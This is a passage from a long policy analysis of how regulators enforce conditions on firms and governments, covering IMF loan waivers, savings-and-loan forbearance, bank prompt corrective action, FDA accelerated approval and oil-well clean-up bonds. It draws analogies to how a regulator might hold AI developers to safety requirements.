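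Reinsberg and colleagues tested two of the links. After an interruption, a country's rating among institutional investors fell by up to 1.77 points, about 27 percent of a standard deviation. In monthly data for 30 emerging economies, bond spreads, the extra interest that investors demand over safe bonds, reacted immediately. The researchers relied on earlier work for the last link, in which higher borrowing costs send a country back to the IMF, and they describe the complete trap as a conjecture. Of two older studies they review, one found that portfolio investment fell after suspensions in 106 developing countries, while the other found no significant effect on capital flows. It is also difficult to separate the effect of an interruption from that of the economic trouble that led to it.

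If they are right, punishing a borrower for one breach makes its next promise harder to keep. The punishment lowers the borrower's chance of surviving if it complies next time, which is c in the compliance inequality.

The IMF's own assessment is more favourable. Its *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) found that three-quarters of the programmes under way between September 2011 and the end of 2017 had achieved at least some success. For ordinary loans, success meant that the country had solved its problems in paying the rest of the world and could manage without further help, while its economy grew. For subsidized loans to poor countries, "significant progress" towards a sustainable position was enough.

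This measures how the country fared, and a country can fare well after missing several targets. A programme could be interrupted, resume and still count as a success. The three-quarters figure also includes partial successes. The IMF conducted the review itself, but still found that fewer governments were completing their programmes and that delays in structural reforms had increased. The IMF's growth forecasts had often been too optimistic, which makes targets harder to meet than they looked at signing.

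### Why governments miss the conditions

Reinsberg and colleagues blame programme interruptions on the IMF demanding too much. After controlling for other influences, they estimate that moving from no structural conditions to 43 in a programme's first year raises the chance of an interruption from 40.4 to 88.8 percent. The highest number in their data was 43, so few governments faced close to that many. The increase averages about one percentage point per condition.

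The conditions most closely linked to failure required governments to reform the public sector, sell state-owned companies or lift price controls. These reforms hurt people who can resist them, including the civil servants who have to carry them out. A government that abolishes food subsidies angers city dwellers at once, while any gain in food production comes later, if at all. Governments also hesitate longer before selling a company than before cutting spending, because a sale is harder to reverse.

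The IMF may also impose more conditions on countries with deeper problems, whose programmes would fail more often anyway. Statistical controls only partly correct for this. A programme with no structural conditions still has an estimated 40 percent chance of interruption, so the number of conditions is at most part of the explanation.

The IMF prefers to talk about "ownership", meaning that the government and the public support the programme as their own. The 2018 review took lower completion rates as a sign of growing problems with ownership. This explains very little, because unfinished programmes are both the evidence of weak ownership and what it is supposed to explain. The review's case studies are more useful. They found strong ownership where a programme built on the country's own reform plans, officials explained it well, or the government was able to carry it out.

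The two explanations overlap, since every extra reform gives the programme more opponents. The IMF has accepted part of the criticism. The staff presentation *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025) describes the IMF's latest review, which covers 132 programmes approved between 2018 and 2024 and proposes more realistic conditions focused on critical reforms.

Others point to the governments that control the IMF. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a policy brief from Boston University, finds that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with less stringent conditions. This explains why some countries are treated more leniently better than it explains why countries break their conditions, because a favoured country with easier conditions should break fewer of them. Favouritism still matters for a regulator's promise to enforce safety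 requirements, because a borrower with powerful allies has less reason to believe that conditions will be enforced.

The IMF may also be lenient with Argentina because the country's debt is so large that the IMF could not withstand its collapse. But much smaller debtors also request waivers, as in the reviews covered by IMF's *Ecuador* (2026) and IMF's *Papua New Guinea* (2026). Claudio Loser, a former head of the IMF's Latin America department, says the IMF can grant waivers when a government misses a target by a small margin or for a justified reason, The Rio Times reports. Argentina's treatment is consistent with both explanations. A fair test would compare large and small debtors that missed similar targets by similar margins.

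### Conditions as a promise the government wants to make

Some economists think a reforming government may want the conditions rather than accept them unwillingly, because they help it keep a promise it would otherwise be tempted to break.

Suppose a government wants to end a fuel subsidy. Lenders would charge it less interest if they believed the subsidy was gone for good, but it faces an election next year. Keeping the reform until then would lose it popularity it values at 10 and bring later benefits it values at 7, so it will restore the subsidy, and lenders know this. If restoring the subsidy also means losing an IMF instalment it values at 5, the government does better to keep the reform, since 7 + 5 is more than 10. The IMF has the same role as the third party who held the bet for Schelling's house buyer.

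Like that third party, the IMF can excuse a government that breaks the condition. If the government expects a waiver half the time, its expected loss from breaking the condition is only 2.5, so it restores the subsidy. With these numbers, the arrangement works only if the chance of a waiver is no higher than 40 percent.

The evidence on investors partly supports this view. If investors punish an interruption, a government that breaks its loan conditions loses more than the instalment, and the IMF does not directly control the extra penalty. But Reinsberg and colleagues measured reactions to interruptions, and a waiver that keeps the programme going probably spares the government much of that penalty too.

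The results on structural reforms are less encouraging. These are the reforms a government should gain most from committing to in advance, because they do harm immediately and bring benefits much later. But programmes that required more of them broke down more often. The penalty for not complying may have been too small to outweigh domestic opposition.

Success among willing governments also proves little. A government that builds an IMF programme around its own reform plan might have carried out the plan without the IMF, in which case the conditions did not bind. The conditions make the clearest difference to a government that wants the reform but would narrowly fail to complete it on its own. Milei's government in Argentina wanted a budget surplus for its own reasons, yet the IMF still agreed to a lower target for 2026.

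### How far a company resembles a borrowing government

An AI developer that raises money in stages is in a similar position to a government waiting for its next loan instalment. An investor or public body could release the money only after the developer passes a safety test, and losing it would hurt the developer. Argentina's loan shows that this arrangement weakens when most of the money is paid out early. The funder then has less to withhold at each later test and more to lose if the company fails.

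But a state cannot be liquidated. Unlike a company about to close, a government that defaults will still owe the IMF and will probably need another loan, so its reputation with lenders keeps some value however badly things go. The state's permanence also weakens the IMF's leverage, because nobody would believe a threat never to lend to a country again.

The IMF lends money as well as setting conditions, which makes the conditions easier to survive. A safety regulator can usually offer only permission, although authorities sometimes control something else that a developer needs, as they did in OpenAI's restructuring. In the earlier example, deterring the desperate developer took an expected fine of 75. If someone lent it money on condition that it held the model back, and the loan raised its chance of surviving the delay from 20 to 50 percent, an expected fine of 37.5 would be enough.

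The effects of waiving a safety requirement can also be harder to reverse than those of waiving an IMF loan condition. A government that misses its reserves target in December can buy more dollars by June, and the delay mainly hurts its own citizens and creditors. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it can fix the next version but cannot take back the first.

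## Failing savings banks and the rule that forces regulators to act

The IMF's Board can always grant another waiver, but American bank regulators have had much less freedom since 1991, because the law requires them to restrict a bank when its capital falls below certain levels and eventually to close it. Congress passed this rule after regulators spent most of the 1980s excusing insolvent savings and loan associations, at great cost to taxpayers.

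### How the savings and loans became insolvent

A savings and loan took deposits and lent the money as home mortgages, mostly at fixed rates. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, it had to pay depositors more while its old mortgages earned the same. The mortgages also lost value. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the agency that insures bank deposits, gives the example of a $100,000 loan paying 8 percent. At the new rates it might have been worth only $80,000, but the savings and loan still owed its depositors $100,000.

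A firm's capital is its assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. Excluding intangible assets, the industry's capital fell from 5.3 percent of assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982. By the end of that year, 415 institutions with assets of $220 billion were insolvent.

Their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, already had a conditional requirement for this situation. Savings and loans had to hold capital worth at least 5 percent of their insured deposits. The Bank Board lowered the minimum to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982 instead of enforcing it.

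The Bank Board also loosened its accounting rules. An institution that sold mortgages at a loss because rates had risen could spread the loss over ten years and count the part not yet deducted as an asset. A healthy institution that took over an insolvent one with $80,000 of mortgages and $100,000 of deposits could record the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up 67 percent of the industry's capital as the Bank Board measured it. The Bank Board relied on the same figures when deciding whether to act, so its leniency made later enforcement harder.

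A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent institutions in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the industry's insurance fund had $6.3 billion. Many officials believed that the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public by closing many institutions at once. The Bank Board had only about five enforcement lawyers until 1984, so it pursued the strongest cases and compromised on the terms.

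Some institutions could not meet even the lower standard. Between December 1982 and September 1986, 445 of them received forbearance while their capital was below 3 percent, according to *Thrift Industry* (1987), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

### Growth at the insurer's expense

Interest rates fell in 1983 and many savings and loans became profitable again. But institutions holding 35 percent of the industry's assets still had no real capital, and the Bank Board let them grow. Their owners had little left to lose and could take big risks in the hope of becoming solvent again, while insured depositors had no reason to move their money. Congress and several states had also given the industry new powers to lend to property developers and invest in other businesses. From 1982 to 1985 the industry's assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice as fast as banks' assets. Empire Savings,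 near Dallas, grew from $13 million to more than $300 million in two years and failed in March 1984.

The lending could make a weak institution look strong. Suppose it lent a developer $1 million for two years at 12 percent interest, with a 4 percent fee. It could increase the loan to $1.28 million to cover the $240,000 of interest and the $40,000 fee, then pay itself from the extra money. It reported the fee as income immediately, though the developer had not yet paid any of his own money. An institution that kept making such loans could hide the losses on earlier ones.

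Many of the riskiest savings and loans had new owners, attracted by the low capital requirements and wide investment powers. In those cases forbearance tempted desperate managers to gamble and also brought in people who had wanted to gamble from the start. This may help explain why the savings and loans' behavior seems to conflict with Ben-David and colleagues' finding that distressed banks made themselves safer.

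Insolvent institutions also hurt careful competitors by offering high interest rates to attract deposits. By the late 1980s, even well-capitalized banks in Texas had to pay depositors about half a percentage point more than they otherwise would have. Excusing some firms therefore made it harder for the others to follow the rules and stay profitable.

The Bank Board began to tighten its rules in 1984, despite opposition from the industry, the administration and important members of Congress. By then the deposit insurance fund could not pay to close even the institutions that were insolvent under the loosened accounting rules. The fund itself was insolvent by the end of 1986, and Congress did not commit taxpayers' money until 1989.

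### What the delay cost

Between 1986 and 1995, 1,043 savings institutions with $519 billion in assets failed. Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion. The FDIC's history, written a few years earlier, put these slightly higher, at $160 billion and $132 billion.

Comparing these totals with the $25 billion estimate for 1983 exaggerates the effect of delay, because some of the later losses came from institutions that were new or still solvent in 1983. A better estimate comes from the Congressional Budget Office. Its director, Reischauer (1991), told a House task force that closing institutions as soon as they became insolvent could have halved the federal cost. The office attributed $66 billion of a $127 billion total to delay, according to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of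 the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*.

One critic said the budget office had trusted savings banks' own accounts of their worth at insolvency. American Banker's *Budget Office Took Pains in Estimating Bailout* replied that the office's memorandum had explicitly rejected that calculation. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess* found that the cost of delay rose on average between 1985 and 1989, but not in every year, so an official who wanted to wait could sometimes point to a year in which waiting had done no harm.

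The FDIC faced a similar problem with mutual savings banks, which had also lent at fixed rates. It too allowed some forbearance, but it had the money to close failing banks and kept the others under tight control. Their failures cost far less. This is the FDIC's assessment of its own work, but the national commission also thought the FDIC's forbearance had been more successful, partly because the FDIC limited growth and used fewer accounting devices.

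Ending the leniency was also expensive. In 1989 Congress ordered savings and loans to stop counting goodwill as capital, which pushed many below the minimum. Firms that had taken over insolvent institutions on the understanding that goodwill would count sued the government, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had broken its contracts. Curry and Shibut report that courts had awarded $983 million in six cases by July 2000, though appeals continued. A regulator that writes a waiver into an agreement may therefore be making a credible commitment to leniency.

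### One bank under prompt corrective action

The 1991 rule, called prompt corrective action, is in *Title 12* of the U.S. Code. It sorts banks into five bands by capital. Regulators choose most of the dividing lines, but they must classify a bank as critically undercapitalized if its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls below 2 percent of its total assets. They may set this threshold higher.

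Suppose the lines are at 5, 4, 3 and 2 percent, and a bank with $1 billion in assets and $60 million in capital begins to lose money on its loans.

| Total losses ($ million) | Assets ($ million) | Capital ($ million) | Capital as share of assets | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | Well capitalized |
| 15 | 985 | 45 | 4.6% | Adequately capitalized |
| 25 | 975 | 35 | 3.6% | Undercapitalized |
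| 35 | 965 | 25 | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| 43 | 957 | 17 | 1.8% | Critically undercapitalized |

No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. After losing $15 million, this bank can pay its shareholders just under $6 million at most.

Once the bank's losses reach $25 million, it generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. The regulator may accept the plan only if it is realistic and any parent company guarantees it, up to a limit. Until the regulator accepts a plan, the bank may not increase its assets, and it needs permission to open branches, buy companies or enter new lines of business.

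Once the bank's capital falls to $35 million, the regulator must take at least one stronger measure. It can order the bank to sell shares, merge, shrink, lower the interest it pays on deposits or dismiss its managers. To get back to 4 percent, the bank would have to raise about $14 million of new capital, or sell about a third of its assets and use the money to repay depositors. The limits on growth and deposit rates prevent the bank from doing what Empire Savings did.

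At $43 million, the bank is critically undercapitalized, and the regulator has 90 days to put it into receivership, in which an official takes control to sell it or wind it up. The regulator can do something else only if it documents why that would be better and the FDIC agrees. This permission lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new case. The FDIC has a reason to be strict because its insurance fund pays for the losses.

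A later, stricter deadline requires the regulator to appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the band. An exception is available only if the bank is solvent, is following an approved plan, is profitable or has steadily improving earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of the regulator and the FDIC must also both certify that they do not expect it to fail.

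The law also makes it harder for regulators to hide their mistakes. If a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must generally report on how the agency supervised the bank, and the agency must release the report on request.

### A trigger that fires too late

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the rule's first serious test. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, found that 489 of 8,494 insured banks became undercapitalized between January 2006 and March 2010, and that 291 of those failed. Regulators generally imposed the required restrictions and promptly closed critically undercapitalized banks. The inspectors general concluded that these actions limited forbearance and helped stop troubled banks from taking large risks to rebuild their capital.

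The failures were still expensive. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that went through the process and failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through it. This comparison understates what the rule achieved because it leaves out banks that raised capital and recovered, and any that held more capital to avoid the restrictions.

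The main problem was that reported capital lags behind a bank's actual losses. The bank in the example still reports $17 million of capital when it reaches the last band. If its assets are really worth 6 percent less than its accounts show, its debts already exceed its assets by about $40 million. Managers can also delay the trigger by being slow to admit that borrowers will not repay.

Regulators often knew about the trouble earlier. GAO found that more than 80 percent of failed banks had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or waited until the last days before the bank failed or became undercapitalized. They could have acted sooner, because the law lets them treat a bank with unsafe practices more strictly than its capital alone would require. The inspectors general found that regulators still had difficulty restraining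 risky banks while those banks were profitable.

GAO showed that bad loans and a shortage of ready cash helped predict failure, and it recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. An AI regulator would also have to choose what triggers action. If it relied on serious incidents, it would act after the harm had begun. Relying on test results could let it act before release, but it would stop more safe models.

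The failures of 2023 showed how far a bank's reported capital could lag behind its losses. Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value as rates rose. Accounting rules allowed it to leave out of its capital any losses on bonds it intended to hold until they matured. At the end of 2022 these excluded losses were about $15 billion, almost as much as the bank's equity, yet it still counted as well capitalized. On 9 March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Lenient accounting had helped hide similar losses at the savings and loans forty years earlier.

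### Closing a firm without stranding its customers

A regulator will find it easier to close a bank if the customers barely notice. The FDIC usually tries to sell a failed bank's deposits and many of its loans to a healthy bank, so that people can keep using their accounts. GAO reported that in 281 of the 414 failures between 2008 and 2011, the FDIC persuaded buyers to take assets by promising to share later losses on them. The FDIC estimated that this saved its fund more than $40 billion compared with liquidating the assets, though nobody can observe what liquidation would have cost.

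In the earlier example, a regulator did not enforce the rule against a desperate developer because closing it would cost the public 40, while tolerating the breach would cost 25. If an orderly sale reduced the cost of closure to 20, the regulator would enforce the rule, and the developer would have reason to believe the threat. Plans for keeping an AI developer's services running could reduce the cost of closure in this way. But the buyer of a failed developer might also acquire the unsafe model, so the sale would have to bind the buyer to the same safety condition.

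Orderly closure also takes money and staff. The Bank Board had the legal power to act against insolvent savings and loans, but everyone could see that its fund was too small to close them all.

### The risk of closing firms that would have survived

A firm that breaches a condition may still survive. Of the 489 banks that became undercapitalized, 198 were not among the failures counted by the inspectors general. If regulators had closed every bank at that point, they would have closed these as well as the 291 that failed. An earlier trigger for closure would reduce the lag but close more viable firms, so the law begins with restrictions.

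Whether waiting makes sense depends on what the firm can do in the meantime. Suppose closing an insolvent bank would cost 10 today. If it stays open, it may recover and cost nothing, or fail later and cost 20. Waiting is cheaper on average only if the chance of recovery is above 50 percent. If restrictions on growth and risk keep the later loss to 12, a chance above about 17 percent is enough. This helps explain how forbearance could work better for mutual savings banks than for savings and loans. Woodward (1993), the chief economist for the House Budget Committee's Republican staff, pointed out that most troubled savings and loans never recovered.

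Closures can also damage other firms. If a regulator sells many failed banks' property at once, prices may fall and weaken the remaining banks. Frightened depositors may also withdraw money from sound banks. During the 2008 crisis, regulators used emergency powers to help some large banks because they feared that their failure would undermine confidence in the whole system. In March 2023, the government protected all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those above the insurance limit, to prevent further runs.

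These rescues may have been right at the time, but they also lead the largest banks and their customers to expect that the government will soften the consequences of failure. The rule is therefore most believable for small banks, which the FDIC can close on a Friday and sell by Monday. There are only a few frontier developers, and a regulator might find closing one as hard as closing a very large bank.

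## Early drug approval: selling first and proving the benefit later

The FDIC can close a small bank over a weekend because another bank takes over the accounts. But when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) orders a medicine off the market, patients may have nothing to switch to. Accelerated approval makes this more likely. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before proving that it helps patients, on condition that the company proves this afterwards.

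### How accelerated approval works

A company normally has to show in clinical trials that its drug improves how patients feel, function or survive, which can take years. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, it can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit. A cancer drug might win approval because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, but neither federal law nor the FDA specifies how likely, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

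The company must then carry out a confirmatory trial, which measures the benefit itself. The FDA can grant full approval if the trial succeeds and can withdraw the drug if it fails. Under the IMF's prior actions, a government must act before it gets the money, whereas a drug company can earn money for years before the trial produces results.

### Why a company may want a late result

Suppose a company's only drug earns $100 million a year, and the company thinks the confirmatory trial has a 40 percent chance of failing. Sales would end if the trial failed and otherwise stay the same. Delaying the result by a year is then worth $40 million to the company on average.

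A large company would see this as extra profit, but a small one may need it to survive. Suppose the small company will have a second drug ready in three years, and sales of the first must pay its bills until then. If the trial's results arrive on schedule after two years, the company has a 60 percent chance of surviving. If they arrive after four years, it is certain to survive until the second drug is ready. In the compliance inequality, *c* is 0.6 and *b* is 1, so only an expected fine of at least 40 percent of the company's value would make it finish the trial on time.

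A company that is confident in its drug gains much less from delaying the trial, and may want full approval quickly to end the threat of withdrawal. The companies with the most reason to delay are therefore the ones that doubt their drugs, and their patients most need the results.

### How many trials are late

The FDA's main drug centre granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and the end of 2021. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the HHS inspector general, shows that 104 of these still had incomplete confirmatory trials in May 2022, and that 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. The delays for those 35 averaged about 20 months, Medical Economics reports, but four were between five and twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, spent more than $18 billion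 from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

This count leaves out trials that finished late. Researchers included them in a study described by HCPLive, and found that 54 of 100 trials completed or due before September 2021 had missed their deadlines. Half of the 54 had finished by then, typically about a year late.

These figures do not show why the trials were late. A company studying a rare disease may struggle to find enough patients. Early approval can make this harder, because patients who can get a drug on prescription have little reason to join a trial that may give them a placebo.

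### Makena

Makena was an injection meant to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already had a premature baby. Its history before approval shows how much leverage the FDA has before a drug goes on sale. FDA reviewers doubted both the surrogate endpoint (fewer births before a certain week of pregnancy) and the trial behind it. The FDA told the company it would not approve the drug without more evidence. The company formally disputed this, but the FDA did not change its position and the company accepted it. The FDA approved Makena in February 2011, after three rounds of review, and left most of the statistical reviewer's remaining concerns to a confirmatory trial.

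In 2019 that trial found no benefit and did not reproduce the effect on early births that the FDA had based its approval on. An advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The company refused to withdraw Makena voluntarily, arguing that the drug filled an unmet need and deserved further study. The FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing, which was not held until October 2022. A second committee then voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA ended the approval in April 2023.

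Makena was the first accelerated-approval drug that the FDA formally forced off the market, Fortune (2023) reported. In earlier cases, companies had withdrawn their drugs once the FDA made clear that it intended to act. Makena's maker resisted and gained years of sales. Losing the approval cost it future revenue, so each month of delay brought in another month's income. Meanwhile, women kept taking a drug whose possible side effects included blood clots and depression.

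Covis (2023), the last company to sell Makena, pointed out that the drug had been the only approved treatment for these women. That made withdrawal harder to defend in public, although the lack of an approved alternative does not make an ineffective drug work.

### How Sarepta won its first approval

Sarepta Therapeutics makes drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal genetic disease that mainly affects boys. Patients' muscles waste away because their bodies make almost none of the protein dystrophin. Sarepta's first drug, eteplirsen, was supposed to help the body make a shortened version of the protein.

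The FDA's *Summary Review* (2016) includes an internal memo on the dispute that followed. The main study had only 12 patients, and the FDA's reviewers considered its early dystrophin measurements unreliable. In June 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, asked Sarepta in writing for results from another study. If they showed a "meaningful" increase in dystrophin, the FDA expected to approve eteplirsen within four business days. The average increase was about 0.3% of the normal level.

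The reviewers thought this too small to predict any benefit, and an advisory committee had already voted narrowly against approval. Woodcock approved the drug anyway, and the FDA's commissioner let her decision stand. "Meaningful" was the kind of vague term Schelling warned against, so each side could claim that its reading was correct.

Woodcock also told the FDA's dispute board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized". Without approval, she said, the company would not have enough money to keep studying eteplirsen and the similar drugs it was developing. Sarepta's weak finances became an argument for leniency before it had sold any of the drug. The approval did help its finances. Its shares rose by more than 80 percent, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, and it received a voucher for faster review of another drug. It planned to sell the voucher.

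In return, Sarepta had to complete a confirmatory trial by 2021. In January 2025 the inspector general reported that the trial was still delayed. By then the FDA had approved two more Sarepta drugs, Vyondys 53 in 2019 and Amondys 45 in 2021, based on the same surrogate endpoint. One FDA reviewer doubted that a later Duchenne drug met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

The trial of Vyondys and Amondys failed in November 2025. Sarepta (2026) reported that, among 225 patients, those on the drugs climbed four steps slightly faster than those on placebo, by 0.06 steps per second. If the drugs did nothing, a difference at least that large would arise about 31 percent of the time. Sarepta said the pandemic had disrupted the trial, and that leaving out 23 patients doubled the difference and brought it close to statistical significance. Sarepta's explanation could be right, but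 a company that chooses which patients to leave out after seeing the results can make a chance difference look real.

In April 2026 Sarepta asked the FDA to grant Vyondys and Amondys full approval despite the failed trial, citing records of patients treated outside it. The FDA has until 28 February 2027 to decide, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*. Analysts cited in the article suggested that recent departures from the FDA's leadership might make it more lenient towards rare diseases. Sarepta reported that the drug family that includes these two drugs and eteplirsen brought in $228.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, or 69 percent of its product revenue. Losing Vyondys and Amondys would hurt the company far more than it would have in 2019.

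### The three-day refusal over Elevidys

Sarepta's best-known product is Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne. It received full approval in June 2024, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment*, so the 2025 dispute over it concerned safety rather than a late trial. The dispute still shows how a company may respond when a regulator asks it to stop selling a product it depends on.

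Two Elevidys patients died of liver failure, in March and June 2025. Sarepta stopped supplying patients who could no longer walk but kept supplying those who could. A third patient then died after receiving a different, experimental Sarepta therapy. On Friday 18 July the FDA asked the company to halt all Elevidys shipments. Sarepta (2025) told families the same day that it would keep shipping to patients who could walk, but on Monday it announced a pause.

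The FDA could not have forced Sarepta's drug off the market quickly. Formal removal can take months or years, according to Value the Markets' *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure*, so the agency usually asks informally and companies almost always agree. But the FDA could put pressure on Sarepta in other ways, and on the day of the request it also suspended some of the company's other gene therapy trials and revoked its "platform technology" designation. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen said that refusing would have "irreparably damaged" the company's relationship with the agency.

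Sarepta expected to need the FDA's permission many more times, so it had reason to protect its reputation with the agency. A company about to close, or one with no other products awaiting approval, would have had less reason to give in. The pause was also short. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) reports that about a week later the FDA recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk, after investigators concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to Elevidys. The TD Cowen analyst had expected a pause of three to six months, which would have been a much harder test of Sarepta's willingness to comply.

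Even so, the episode badly hurt Sarepta. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that its shares rose 18 percent on 28 July as shipments resumed, but at $13.86 a share the company was still worth only $1.24 billion. That was less than half the product revenue Sarepta had originally forecast for 2025. It also laid off about 500 people in July. In November the FDA limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who could walk, and required its strongest warning about liver injury.

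Most of this loss probably came from the deaths, which frightened patients and doctors, rather than from the pause. Sarepta survived and reported an operating profit in early 2026. By July 2026 it was bringing in a new chief executive to deal with declining Elevidys sales and new competition, according to Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*.

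The FDA's timing raises doubts about how consistently it enforces safety. According to BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta’s Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle*, analysts at William Blair, another investment bank, noted that the FDA had known about the third death since 3 July. They suspected that it acted because the public had found out. If they were right, a company might reasonably expect more leniency when the public doesn't know about a problem.

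### Checking before and after people depend on the product

The FDA had much the same scientific doubts about Makena before and after approving it. Before 2011, the company earned nothing from the drug until it satisfied the reviewers, but after 2019 it kept earning until the FDA had completed a long procedure. A regulator that tested an AI model before release would have an advantage like the FDA's before approval, if it had the power to block the release.

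Approval also changes who loses from enforcement. Once doctors have built treatment around a drug, withdrawing it disrupts the care of identifiable people, many of whom believe it is helping them. Their distress gives the regulator a reason not to enforce, even if the drug does nothing. When Sarepta paused Elevidys, the patients' group PPMD (2025) acknowledged how distressing this was for families already scheduled for treatment.

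Checking before sale does not remove this pressure, however, because a public eager for a new product can influence a regulator much as existing customers can. Eteplirsen was not yet on sale when the FDA reviewed it, but families had read an early paper that greatly exaggerated its effect. FDA staff met boys with Duchenne and their parents several times, and one reviewer described the meetings as "intense" and "intimidating". Members of Congress wrote in support of approval.

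Another authority can sometimes act when the regulator will not. The FDA gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021, despite its own statisticians' objections. The following year, Medicare limited coverage to patients in certain clinical trials. In 2024 the manufacturer announced that it would stop selling the drug, so the FDA did not have to withdraw its approval.

### The case for early access

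Woodcock defended leniency by arguing that regulators worry too much about approving drugs that do not work and too little about rejecting drugs that do. When a disease is fatal, patients suffer most of the harm from a wrong rejection. She accepted that accelerated approval would sometimes lead to mistakes, since otherwise it would be no different from ordinary approval.

Accelerated approval gets drugs to patients about three years sooner, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025), and several cancer drugs approved this way have significantly extended survival. Companies or the FDA later withdraw 15 to 20 percent of the drugs after trials fail to show a benefit. The other 80 to 85 percent have not all been shown to work, because many of their trials are unfinished.

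Suppose a new drug has a 70 percent chance of working. Each year of treatment gives a patient a benefit of 10 if the drug works and does harm of 5, through side effects and cost, if it does not. Early access is then worth 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 a year on average, or 16.5 over three years. If a confirmatory trial fails and the chance that the drug works drops to 10 percent, each further year does the patient a net harm of 3.5 on average. The reasoning that supports early approval also supports quick trials and quick withdrawal.

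It becomes harder to apply when the disease is fatal. If a working drug would be worth 50 a year to the patient instead of 10, keeping it on sale after the failed trial is still worth 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. Families of patients with Duchenne may reasonably accept odds that would not justify keeping Makena on sale. But insurers bear much of the cost, and a drug that does not work may keep patients from joining trials of something better.

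### What Congress changed in 2022

A law signed on 29 December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and gives it a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. According to RAPS, companies must update the FDA on their trials' progress every six months. The law also required the FDA to set up an internal council to make its use of accelerated approval more consistent.

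Requiring an early start should help most with delay, because a company has fewer ways to put off the result once patients have joined the trial. Lecanemab, another Alzheimer's drug, received accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval later that year, after its confirmatory trial succeeded. That trial must have been well advanced before the law passed, so it shows the benefit of an early start but isn't evidence that the law works. A small company may also be unable to pay for a large trial before it has anything to sell. The FDA can decide case by case whether to insist on an early start, so its officials could still make the argument that Woodcock made for Sarepta.

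There is little evidence yet of the law's effect. The counts of late trials cover approvals granted before the law passed, and the FDA held the Makena hearing before Congress acted. Lawyers writing in JD Supra expect that companies will still have an adequate chance to propose solutions before losing an approval. The new council met twice in 2023 and produced a one-page report. The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA define when the council must advise on a drug. The FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026.

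## Clean-up bonds for oil wells and coal mines

A drug company with accelerated approval must run a trial while its drug is earning money, but an oil company's last obligation comes after its well has run dry. The company must then plug the well, because an open well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, and brings in no revenue. A company whose other wells are also running dry may not have the money for it.

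A company can then use bankruptcy to avoid paying for the clean-up. In 2007 the city of Midland, Texas, complained that a well run by Heritage Standard, a small Dallas company, had contaminated its groundwater. The state regulator ordered a clean-up, but the company filed for bankruptcy in 2010 and left six other wells for the state to deal with, Inside Climate News reports. DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting, Faltering Oil and Gas Firms* reports that courts have ruled that a bankrupt owner must still plug its wells. But "if the money is gone, the money is gone," bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet says in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026).

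### How a bond works

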